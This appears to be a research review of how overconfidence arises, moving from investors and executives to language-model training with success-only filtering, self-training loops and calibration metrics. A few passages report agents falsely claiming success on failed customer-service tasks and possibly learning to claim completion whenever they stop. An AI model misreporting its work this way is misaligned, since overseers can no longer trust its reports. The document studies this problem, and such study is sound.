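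Forecasters narrowed their next range by about 4% of the average width after a hit and widened it by about 5% after a miss. Deaves and colleagues present the narrowing as support for Gervais and Odean, but they acknowledge that equal reactions to hits and misses are, strictly speaking, inconsistent with self-attribution bias. Chance could also produce the whole pattern. A range that happens to be unusually wide is more likely to contain the index, and the same forecaster's next range will probably be narrower even if he has learned nothing.

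Among these forecasters, those with three more years in the markets gave ranges that missed the outcome about 1.2 percentage points more often. Their predictions were less accurate, but they were not significantly more certain than others. This does not fit the idea that they over-credited their successes, which would have made them more certain.

*Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (Billett and Qian, 2008) compared chief executives' first acquisitions with their later ones, using the buyer's share price at the announcement. First deals had no effect on the buyer's value on average. Later deals reduced it by 1.5% on average, according to Newswise's *Researchers link questionable mergers to CEO arrogance*, which describes the sample as deals by public companies from 1980 to 2002. Executives whose earlier acquisitions had gone better were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still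 lost value.

Executives may buy the best targets first and have poorer ones left, or they may want to run a larger company even at the shareholders' expense. Billett and Qian offer evidence against the second explanation. Executives bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones, which makes little sense if they expected the price to fall. Share prices are also an imperfect measure of these deals. Billett and Qian found that investors anticipate acquisitions by executives who have made them before, so the share price already reflects part of a later deal's effect when the company announces it.

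### Trading after lucky gains

If success breeds overconfidence, a rising market should make many investors overconfident at once. *Investor Overconfidence and Trading Volume* (Statman, Thorley and Vorkink, 2006) found that trading rises for many months after high returns. A very good month for the market adds about one extra month's worth of trading over the next six, according to Vorkink in a Brigham Young University account. The researchers interpret the response to market-wide returns as overconfidence, because overconfidence makes people trade shares of all kinds. When trading in a single share rises after that share's own high returns, they attribute the rise to the disposition effect, in which holders sell to take their gains.

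But trading volume is an indirect sign of what people believe about themselves. *Do Investors Trade More When Stocks Have Performed Well?* (Griffin, Nardari and Stulz, 2007) reports a strong link between past returns and trading in many of the 46 national markets studied. An earlier version, *Stock Market Trading and Market Conditions*, favours an explanation other than overconfidence: taking part in the market takes time and money, and after high returns more people decide it is worth it. They may be wrong about the market without overrating their own skill. The link is stronger among individual investors than among institutions, but that fits both explanations, since individuals may be more prone to overconfidence and may also need more time and money to take part.

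Share lotteries in India provide a cleaner test because they made the gains random. When too many people applied for shares in a company listing on the stock exchange for the first time, a draw decided who received them. *Learning from noise* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2021) compared winners and losers of these draws among 1.5 million investors. Winners whose new shares rose then traded more in their other holdings than investors who lost the draw, while winners whose new shares fell traded less.

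A windfall could also increase trading by giving people more money to trade with. *Learning from noise*, the researchers' VoxEU column on the study, argues that a changed view of one's own ability explains the results best, because investors who think their judgment has improved will act on it more often and so turn over more of their portfolios. An earlier version by Ramadorai, Balasubramaniam and Anagol also reports that gains and losses had symmetric effects, and that investors who had won several earlier draws reacted less. They may have learned to discount luck, or the people who kept applying may have been less impressionable from the start.

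These investors mistook luck for skill, and they gave bad luck as much weight as good. By itself, this error would make some people overconfident and others underconfident. It makes a group overconfident overall only if its members see more gains than losses, which happens when a market rises or when investors sell mainly their winners.

### When most people can rationally think they are above average

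Some apparent overconfidence is not an error. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that most members of a group can think they are probably better than the median member even if they all apply Bayes's rule correctly.

Suppose that 50 of 100 investors are able and 50 are poor, and none knows which group he is in. They all take an easy test, which every able investor and 60% of the poor ones pass. The 20 who fail learn that they are poor. The 80 who pass are 50 able investors and 30 poor ones, so each of them should put his chance of being able at 62.5%. If a survey then asks all 100 whether they are in the better half, 80% will answer "probably", which is correct given their test results.

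A finding that most people call themselves better than average therefore doesn't prove bias, which weakens much of the older evidence. But a group of rational people with correct starting beliefs can't put its average chance of being in the top half above 50%. In the example, the average is still 50%, with 80 investors at 62.5% and 20 at zero.

Gödker and colleagues asked participants for such a probability. Those who had sold winners gave an average of 60.7%, which is too high for a rational group, and those who had sold losers gave an average of 44.7%, which is too low. The groups were assigned at random, so they should not have differed in skill. The combined average was about 53%, so the participants as a whole were only slightly overconfident, but the computer's choice of sales had raised one group's estimates and lowered the other's.

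The Dutch survey is weaker evidence because each customer gave only a single estimate of his rank, which does not show how uncertain he was.

### Do people give good news about themselves extra weight?

Laboratory experiments can test the trader's bias directly. Participants take a test, state the probability that they scored in the top half, and receive a hint about whether they did. The researchers know how often the hint is right, so they can calculate how much each participant's estimate should change.

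In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao truthfully told people how they compared with others in their group on intelligence and physical attractiveness. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes's rule requires, but discounted bad news. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Markus Möbius and colleagues gave students hints, correct 75% of the time, about whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence quiz. Students reacted too little to both kinds of news, especially to bad news.

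Neither result exactly matches the Gervais–Odean rule, in which the trader overreacts to success and reacts correctly to failure, but the consequences can be similar. Suppose a student starts at 50% and should move to 75% after a good hint or 25% after a bad one. If she instead moves to 70% or 35%, she under-reacts to both. Yet after one hint of each kind, her estimate is about 56%, when it should be back at 50%.

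In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared how people respond to news about their own performance, about money and about neutral facts. They departed from Bayes's rule in much the same way in every case, and overall they gave bad news more weight than good. If the same asymmetry appears for neutral facts, it cannot be caused by a wish to think well of oneself, which is the usual explanation. Gödker and colleagues cite Eil and Rao among the evidence that people respond more to good news about themselves, but Coutts's results leave that claim in doubt.

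The evidence that people give their successes too much weight is weaker than the evidence that a skewed set of results makes them overconfident. This difference matters for the remedy. A complete record helps people who have forgotten their failures, as it did Walters and Fernbach's investors, but it doesn't help people who count every success twice. It also isn't enough for people who see their failures but don't count them. Gödker's participants saw their unrealised gains and losses in every period and still judged themselves by the shares that the computer had sold.

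## Does training only on successes act like biased credit?

Participants in Gödker and colleagues' experiments became overconfident because they judged themselves on a skewed set of results. Developers often train agents on an even more skewed set, one with no failures. Anyone who mistook that set for the agent's full record would badly overrate the agent. It is harder to tell whether training on it makes the agent overrate itself.

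### How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

The standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, presents it as a way round a shortage of good examples: the model writes many responses to each prompt, a person or another model picks the best, and developers discard the rest. For agents, a pass-or-fail check usually does the picking:

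1. The agent attempts each task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. A check, such as a set of unit tests, marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. Developers keep the passes and discard the failures.
4. They fine-tune the model on the passes, which makes every step in them more probable, including the useless ones.
5. The new model attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

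An early version, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), used this cycle to improve a model's written reasoning. It trained the model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When the model got a problem wrong, *STaR* gave it the correct answer, had it write reasoning to justify that answer, and added this reasoning to the training set. The set therefore included solutions to problems the model had failed to solve unaided.

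Current agents are trained with much the same filter on far longer tasks. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) builds coding tasks from 100,000 changes to public software projects, and the hardest tasks take an agent hours. Only attempts that pass every unit test enter the fine-tuning set. These attempts come from a stronger model, Kimi K3, so this stage is not strictly a self-improvement loop. The fine-tuned model then trains on its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which uses failures as well as successes.

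### Why developers discard the failures

Training an agent on everything it produces can ruin it. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) had GLM-4.6, a large open model, work through chains of related changes to real software, and then fine-tuned it on its own attempts. A filter compared each change with the one human programmers had made and kept the attempt if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1. GLM-4.6 also did the grading and could see the correct answer.

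The original model averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the average to 0.205 without the filter and raised it to 0.421 with the filter. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, the score fell from 0.608 to 0.090 without the filter and rose to 0.618 with it. The filter mainly prevented damage, because the model trained with it was only slightly better than the original on average and did worse on two of the five benchmarks.

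Failures did much less harm when a weak model learned from a stronger one. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model that initially solved 7.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Training on 5,000 of a stronger agent's successes raised this to 30.9%, while training on those plus 5,000 failures raised it to 28.5%. Training on the failures alone also raised it to 28.5%, averaged over three training runs.

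A failed attempt can evidently contain a lot of sound work. Slinko and colleagues read 20 attempts by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones to be mistakes. They then had another model mark the harmful steps in all 5,000 failures. Those steps stayed in the student's context, but it was not trained to imitate them, and it reached 32.2%.

In *Terminal-World* (2026), removing failed attempts from the training data made the trained agent worse. By majority vote, four judge models marked 67.7% of the attempts that failed the automatic check as completed. The check may have been too strict, or the judge models may have mislabeled failed attempts that had convincing transcripts.

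### What the successes alone imply

The trader from the finance model shows how far a success filter can mislead an observer. He is equally likely to have high ability (right nine times in ten) or low ability (right half the time). After five successes in ten, a rational observer puts the odds against high ability at about 165 to 1 and his expected chance of being right at 0.502.

Suppose someone removes the five failures without telling the observer. Each of the five successes multiplies the odds by 1.8, so the odds become 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1 in favour, and the expected ability rises to 0.880. The last column of the table gives the value of γ, the biased trader's extra weight on each success, that would produce the same error from the full record.

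| Successes in ten | Estimate from full record | Estimate from successes alone | Equivalent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.865 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.880 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.889 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.894 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.896 | 1.5 |

Keeping only successes distorts the record most when failures are common, because developers then discard more of it. In the long run a poor trader succeeds half the time, so removing his failures is equivalent to a γ of 5, far above 2.78, the threshold beyond which he never learns his true ability. After a hundred attempts and fifty successes, an observer who saw only the successes would put the odds of high ability at more than five trillion to one. As successes accumulate, the observer approaches certainty that the trader has high ability, whether or not he does, because the observer never sees evidence against it.

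An observer who knows that failures are filtered out should keep his initial estimate of 0.7, because he would see only successes whether the trader was able or poor. If he also learns that there were ten attempts, he can infer the five failures and arrive at 0.502. A training set could therefore omit every failed attempt and still support a correct estimate if it included a count of them. People do not reliably make this correction. Gödker and colleagues told some participants that the computer was selling winners on purpose, and the sales still raised their opinion of their own skill.

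### When luck passes the check

Training only on successes also gives credit to actions that succeeded by chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble. One gamble yields 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average across all outcomes. The recorded attempts contain the sure option and this gamble equally often.

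Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the sure reward and one-third gambled and won. An agent that copies these attempts will gamble a third of the time and earn an average of −0.17, whereas always taking the sure reward would earn it 1. Collecting more data does not help, because the filter removes every lost gamble.

To fix this, Paster and colleagues group attempts by what the agent did, ignoring how chance events turned out, and label each attempt with its group's average reward. Their agent earned the maximum score of 1.0 on a gambling task, while an agent trained in the usual way to aim for a given reward earned −0.02. In the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum was also 1.0, their agent earned 0.81 and the other earned 0.57.

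The recorded attempts in these experiments are fixed. A loop that collects new attempts in each round would gradually drop the gamble, because the sure option passes twice as often. The gamble's share would fall to a third after the first round, a fifth after the second and a ninth after the third. Repetition can thus correct the agent's choice of action, but the attempts kept in every round would still include only the gambles that won, so they would remain a poor guide to the gamble's chances.

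*STaR* runs into the same difficulty with questions that a model can easily get right by guessing. Suppose a model can work out 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the other 60. If half the guesses are right, a filter that checks only answers keeps 70 solutions, including 30 whose reasoning did not produce the answer. Weak unit tests similarly let faulty programs through.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

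A model that learns from successful behaviour can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

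Then the model has to choose without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, when the true chance is one half. To avoid this error, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which can affect what happens next but is not evidence of where the prize already was.

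Success filtering can create the same problem without an expert. If an agent opens boxes at random and we keep only the attempts in which it found the prize, the data look exactly like the expert's, because the prize is always in the box the agent opened. A model that learned to predict outcomes from these data would expect to win every time, although the agent that produced them won half the time.

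Two things limit the danger for working agents. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion matters less when observations reveal the hidden facts of the task, and a coding agent can read the files before it changes them. Slinko and colleagues say that developers routinely exclude the environment's replies from the text a model learns to predict, so an agent trained this way does not practise predicting the contents of the box. It still practises writing its own reasoning, and in the kept attempts any confident guess about the prize was right.

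### Overestimates that come from choosing

Picking the option that looks best leads to overestimates even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose an agent writes three versions of a program, each with a 50% chance of working. Its estimate for each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, which averages to the correct 50%. It submits the version with the highest estimate. At least one version gets 60% seven times in eight, so the average estimate for the submitted version is 57.5%. With ten versions, it is almost 60%.

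James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They propose moving each estimate towards what was expected beforehand, and moving noisier estimates further. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), Eric Van den Steen showed that people who honestly disagree about which action will work tend to choose actions whose chances they have overestimated. They then credit their successes to their choice and blame their failures on circumstances. This looks like the trader's bias, but it results from choosing overestimated actions.

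Neither argument requires training on past successes. If an agent overrates the work it chose to submit, the choice alone could explain why. The curse also affects filters based on imperfect scores, like the one in *daVinci-Agency*. Some attempts clear the 0.8 threshold because the grader happened to score them too high, so the average score of the kept attempts overstates their quality.

### How the skew could reach the agent's view of itself

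In the cases so far, the overconfident party was either an observer who drew conclusions from the successes or a model that predicted outcomes. Fine-tuning doesn't involve drawing such conclusions, and the text of a typical attempt doesn't include the agent's success rate. Training may also improve the agent, so the agent would make the trader's error only if something in the kept text raised its estimate of its own skill by more than training raised the skill itself.

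Training only on successes may bias how an agent writes its closing messages. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark. It distinguishes false claims of success from honest failures, in which the agent admits that it cannot do something or hands the customer to a human. A success filter removes both from the training data. Removing the false claims should make the agent more truthful, but the filter also leaves it with few examples of how to report a failure.

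When failed attempts are removed from the training data, nearly every remaining claim to have finished is true, so the agent can learn to make the claim whenever it stops work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* raises a similar possibility, that the training signal never separates finishing from claiming to have finished if models always do the work they report during training, but its experiments did not test this. The risk may be greater when the attempts come from a stronger model, as in *Marathoner*, because the student copies claims that were true of the teacher's work but may not be true of its own.

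A filter can also raise the probabilities that an agent states. Agent B in the earlier example gave 90% on the tasks it completed and 50% on those it failed, so it gave 90% on every attempt that passes the filter. If it learns to give 90% on every task, its overconfidence doubles from 20 to 40 points, and its confidence no longer distinguishes successes from failures. Agent A's confidence was less informative, since it gave 70% every time, but the filter would not make it worse, because Agent A also gave 70% on the attempts that pass.

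Researchers can avoid this by training the model's confidence, but not its behaviour, on failed attempts. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question 50 times. They gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result, which was 100% if correct and 0% if incorrect. If 30 of the 50 responses were correct, the target was 80% for a correct response and 30% for an incorrect one. They trained the model's confidence on all the responses, but its reasoning only on the correct ones.

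This cut ECE on eight sets of maths questions from 0.344 to 0.142, but raised it from 0.034 to 0.306 on GSM8K, a set of easier maths questions. The model got about 95% of the GSM8K questions right, so most of the new error must have been underconfidence. Wang and colleagues had balanced the training set so that low confidence appeared as often as high, and low confidence is usually wrong on easy questions. Adding failures helps only if their proportion suits the tasks the model will face.

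A model trained without examples of failure can also be unable to predict it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate possible futures for a car. Half a second before a real collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced the collision in only 9% and 12% of scenes, while the researchers' own model did so in 86%. Some generated futures instead showed the car in front speeding away or the other vehicle vanishing. Differences other than the training data could explain part of the gap, and these models predict traffic, not their own competence. Still, an agent trained only on plans that succeed could plausibly fail in the same way to predict when its own plans will go wrong.

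### Tests of self-assessment after success-only training

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on maths questions. One group of models went through three rounds of *STaR*, learning only from correct solutions. The other group learned from correct solutions too, but also practised judging answers, with "yes" as the label for correct ones and "no" for incorrect ones. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The table gives ECE (lower is better) on the maths benchmark MATH.

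| Model | Before training | Successes only | With correct and incorrect answers labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Yeom and colleagues argue that training only on correct solutions makes models overconfident, but these results only weakly support that claim. Success-only training raised ECE in three of the six models and lowered it in the other three, and only one change was large. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose in four models and fell in two. Training that included the labelled failures gave a lower ECE than success-only training in four models and a higher ECE in the two smallest.

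The one large change was in Qwen-3-4B. Success-only training nearly tripled its ECE on MATH, where it got about 40% of questions right, but cut its ECE from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, where it got about 85% right. Because the model got so few GSM8K questions wrong, its original calibration error there must have been mostly underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, because it would improve calibration on easy questions and worsen it on hard ones. That roughly matches the trader analogy, but the pattern was clear in only one model.

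Small changes in ECE are weak evidence here, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that one extra pass through the training data could lower a confidence-quality score by as much as 0.290, and that results also varied significantly between random seeds. The comparison in *EpiCaR* is also weakened because the second group not only saw failures but also practised the question that the researchers used to measure confidence. A third group that saw only correct solutions and practised answering "yes" about them would show which of the two made the difference.

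No published experiment appears to have compared how agents forecast their own success after training only on successes and after training on both successes and failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* comes close, but all its trained agents learned from both. On WebShop, training without a reward for accurate confidence left AUROC at 0.559, close to the untrained agent's 0.502. Adding any one of six such rewards raised it to between 0.820 and 0.882. Learning from failures may therefore do little to improve an agent's self-assessment unless the agent is also trained to predict them.

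Slinko and colleagues trained models on successes alone, on failures alone and on both, and compared how many tasks each one solved. Researchers could test whether leaving out the failures had inflated a model's estimate of its chance of success by asking for that estimate before each task and comparing it with the model's success rate after training.

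## What repeated training on its own answers does to a model's confidence

Sumit and colleagues trained a small model for five rounds on all of its own answers, right and wrong. Its confidence rose while its accuracy stayed almost the same. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of unfiltered training before they blame a model's overconfidence on a filter that keeps only successful answers.

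### Five rounds without a filter

In each round, Qwen3-1.7B gave short answers to the same 3,000 trivia questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on those ungraded answers for two passes.

The researchers tested the models on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice exam questions. They corrected the original model's overconfidence with a temperature of about 10.5, then applied the same temperature to the final model and measured how far its confidence had moved away from its accuracy.

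Over the five rounds, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704. Mean confidence ended 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. The model's uncorrected ECE rose by only 0.015, which would have largely hidden this gap.

Accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 16 mistakes in 120 answers to 24. AUROC barely reflects this drop because it weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally. But a supervisor who checked only the doubtful answers would miss about 50% more mistakes.

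The 4.9-point drift is small compared with the 55-point gap between predicted and actual success in Kaddour and colleagues' main example. It also comes from one very small model, trained three times with different random seeds. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose, without written reasoning. An agent's estimate of its chances on a long task might not drift the same way.

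### Why training on one's own answers need not change anything

The rise in confidence is a case of sharpening, in which a model assigns more probability to outputs it already favoured. Sumit and colleagues show that self-training does not have to cause it.

Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the model's parameters in the direction that most increases log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer. This direction is the gradient, written ∇log p(y), and it equals ∇p(y)/p(y). If the model draws its training answers from its own distribution, the average gradient is

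Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own answers, the average update is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever its parameters are. The frequent, small updates from likely answers cancel the rare, large updates from unlikely ones.

Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and fine-tuning on an answer moves its probabilities a fifth of the way towards always giving that answer. If it answers A, training raises the probability of A to 76%. If it answers B, training lowers the probability of A to 56%. The average of these two results, weighted by how often each happens, is still 70%.

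The standard loop breaks the condition behind this result in two ways. First, it fits each answer twice, although the model has changed by the second fitting and the answer is no longer a fresh sample from it. In the example, fitting A twice raises its probability to 81%, and fitting B twice lowers A's probability to 45%, so the model prefers B. A's average probability remains 70%, but the model's average confidence in whichever answer it prefers rises from 70% to 73%, with no new information about which answer is right.

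The loop also truncates its samples. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the model picks only from the most likely tokens, just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 96%, the model always picks it. Training then raises that probability to 96.8%, and the other tokens can't be sampled to bring it back down. At the start, only one token could be picked at 73% of the model's steps. After five rounds, this was true at 90% of steps, because training had concentrated more of the probability on the top tokens.

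Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive the same zero-gradient result in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* and show why truncation has a persistent effect. Excluded tokens have a probability of exactly zero in the truncated samples, so training keeps lowering the model's probability for those tokens as long as it is above zero.

Sumit and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the loop's two features separately and together. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens and falls as the model sharpens.

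| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated samples (standard) | 79.5% | +4.9 |
| Two passes, exact samples | 85.6% | +2.6 |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated samples | 88.1% | −0.3 |
| One pass, truncated samples | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| One pass, exact samples | 100.3% | −7.3 |

In the standard loop, entropy fell 60% between the first round and the last. With a single pass over exact samples, it stayed flat, as the argument implies, although the researchers ran this version only once. They attribute most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation. However, part of the benefit of a single pass comes from training less. Two passes over half the answers take as many training steps as one pass over all of them, and produced more than half of the single pass's gain over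 the standard loop.

Entropy stayed flat in this run, but the model's confidence on the exam questions fell to 7.3 points below its accuracy. The zero-gradient argument covers only the average gradient from answers to the training questions, which does not determine the model's confidence on other questions in another format. A particular run can also change the model even when the average gradient is zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on generated data as a random walk, which can end far from where it began even if it favors no direction.

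### Training on the surest answers

Some developers filter a model's answers by its own confidence, hoping to remove bad ones. Sumit and colleagues tried this by training a model on the more confident half of its answers each round. Its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when it trained on a random half for the same number of steps. The model also lost entropy faster with the confidence filter, keeping 83.0% per round compared with 88.1% with random selection.

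Training on the model's most confident answers made it more overconfident than training on randomly chosen ones, but no more overconfident than the standard loop did, which reached 4.9 points after training on twice as many answers. The researchers ran the test once, with one selection rule, and offer the result as a warning. It fits their explanation, because the model has already concentrated its probability on the answers it is confident in.

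Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite rule in *ForTIFAI*. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, skips every training token to which the model already gives more than a set probability. They found that a fine-tuned model gives much higher probabilities to text it wrote than to unseen text. The method aims to prevent model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose rare content and eventually perform worse, and it let models tolerate over 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing. But preventing collapse is a different goal from keeping confidence accurate, and Sumit and colleagues tested how well several anti-collapse methods keep confidence accurate.

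### What the remedies repair

Besides truncated cross-entropy and training for a single pass, the researchers tried focal loss, which gives less weight to a token the more confidently the model predicts it. They also replaced half of the model's answers with correct reference answers, a standard defence against collapse. The last two columns of the table give ECE (lower is better), first with the temperature chosen before training and then with a new temperature chosen without using correct answers.

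| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on surest fifth | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE, old temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | 80.0% | +4.9 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Single pass | 0.727 | 84.4% | −1.7 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | 83.1% | −1.9 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | 90.8% | −13.2 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | 88.1% | −19.0 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

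Single-pass training and truncated cross-entropy kept average confidence close to accuracy but did not significantly improve AUROC. Focal loss improved AUROC and made the model's most confident answers more reliable than before training, but it left the model badly underconfident. Focal loss's advantage may come partly from training less, since three runs were too few to distinguish its results from those of training on half the answers.

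An uncorrected calibration score can be very misleading. Reference answers cut the model's raw expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.072, but this looks like a clear success only because the original model was so overconfident. Measured from a calibrated starting point, they pushed confidence 19 points below accuracy.

The new temperature corrects most of these shifts. After each round, the researchers chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the exam questions matched that of the calibrated original. This requires the questions but not their answers. For every method except label smoothing, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted to the correct answers. Label smoothing trains a model towards a less extreme target and probably changes more than the overall level of confidence. In an 8B model trained only on reference answers, the new temperature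 reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

Matching a model's confidence to its earlier level makes sense only if its ability has not changed much. If training made the model much better, matching could leave it underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* when they matched the confidence of chat models to that of the models developers had built them from. When the two models gave different answers, the older model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the newer one was right, and was usually lower than the newer model's accuracy.

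They solved this by matching confidence only on questions where both models chose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this lowered average ECE across the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU from 23.68% to 8.60%, while a temperature fitted to correct answers lowered it to 9.75%. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses an earlier model's confidence and reports results on MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA comparable to those from fitting with correct answers. An agent that has improved through training would need a similar correction that works on its forecasts as well as on multiple-choice answers.

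Changing the temperature generally does not improve the ranking of answers, so Sumit and colleagues combined it with focal loss. After recalibration, AUROC was 0.750 with focal loss and 0.699 with the standard loop, and ECE was similar for both. Of the methods they tested, only this combination both improved the ranking and corrected the overall level of confidence.

### Revising answers without retraining

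In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose in loops that mostly left the model's parameters unchanged. They tested Llama-2-7B and an 8B Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered MMLU questions, wrote feedback on its own answers, revised them, and repeated this for several rounds. In some versions the model wrote out its reasoning first, and in others the researchers had already fine-tuned it on examples of self-correction.

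By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. But falling accuracy may explain part of the rise in ECE. With plain prompting, Llama's accuracy declined over the rounds, which would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy for an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same.

ECE tended to be lower when the models wrote out their reasoning, especially for Llama. Fine-tuning improved Llama's accuracy and ECE compared with plain prompting, but it gave the DeepSeek-trained model the lowest accuracy of any method and one of the highest ECEs, perhaps because the training examples did not suit a model that already reasoned well.

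Overconfidence grew in these experiments while the parameters stayed fixed, so repeated fitting cannot explain it. The researchers suspect that models favour their own earlier answers, which would be a fault in how they judge answers, not in how they sample them. The experiments show that models can also become overconfident while revising, but they do not confirm the account of sharpening in Sumit and colleagues' loop.

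*Beyond Accuracy* is inconsistent about when to recalibrate. The abstract recommends doing it after every round, while the introduction, results and conclusion favour doing it once at the end. The reported results support doing it once at the end. Recalibrating only at the start or after every round left ECE relatively high, and for Llama, higher than with no recalibration at all. Sumit and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying on a correction made before the loop, since the temperature fitted then became badly out of date under several of their methods.

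### Sharpening is not credit for success

Sharpening can improve a model as well as make it more confident. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it as shifting a model towards the responses that score highest on some measure of the model's own certainty. This adds no outside information, but it helps if the responses the model gives the highest probability are also more often correct. In the paper's tests on maths problems, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, and choosing the most likely of 50 answers often improved accuracy.

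Accuracy has less room to improve this way on factual questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models check their own answers to such questions and kept those that passed. The kept answers were less than one percentage point more accurate than the full set, probably because a model that lacks a fact cannot check an answer against it. This may be why accuracy barely changed in Sumit and colleagues' loop, which also trained on factual questions.

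Training on its own answers can make a model much better at writing code. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a 30B model on its own unchecked programs, the share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They sampled the programs at a high temperature and truncated unlikely tokens, which suppressed stray errors while keeping several reasonable ways to start a program. In another run without truncation, about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code, yet the model still improved to 48.1%. Correct programs cannot have been the main source of that gain. When a model improves this much, higher confidence may also be justified.

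A model can also become more confident by learning from a version of itself that has seen the answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that one such method raised Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on science questions from 89.7% to 97.2%. Accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1, even though they describe this kind of training as a trap that leads to severe overconfidence.

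Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, separated the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of selecting successes. They had a 7B reasoning model write 800 correct solutions while it could see the answer and another 800 while it could not. In a sample of its responses, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared 8.8 times per response when it could see a full solution and 182.5 times when it could not. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions written with the answer visible cut its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on the other set left its score at 51.0%. Both sets contained only correct solutions, so selecting successes cannot explain the difference.

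The trader in Gervais and Odean's model becomes overconfident because he gives his wins too much weight when he judges his ability from his record of wins and losses. The loop that Sumit and colleagues studied had no such record, belief about ability, or weighting rule. It repeated and truncated the model's answers in the same way whether they were right or wrong. Confidence still rose above what accuracy justified, as the trader's does, but the cause was different. Showing the model its failures would not remove that cause, because the model was already training on them.

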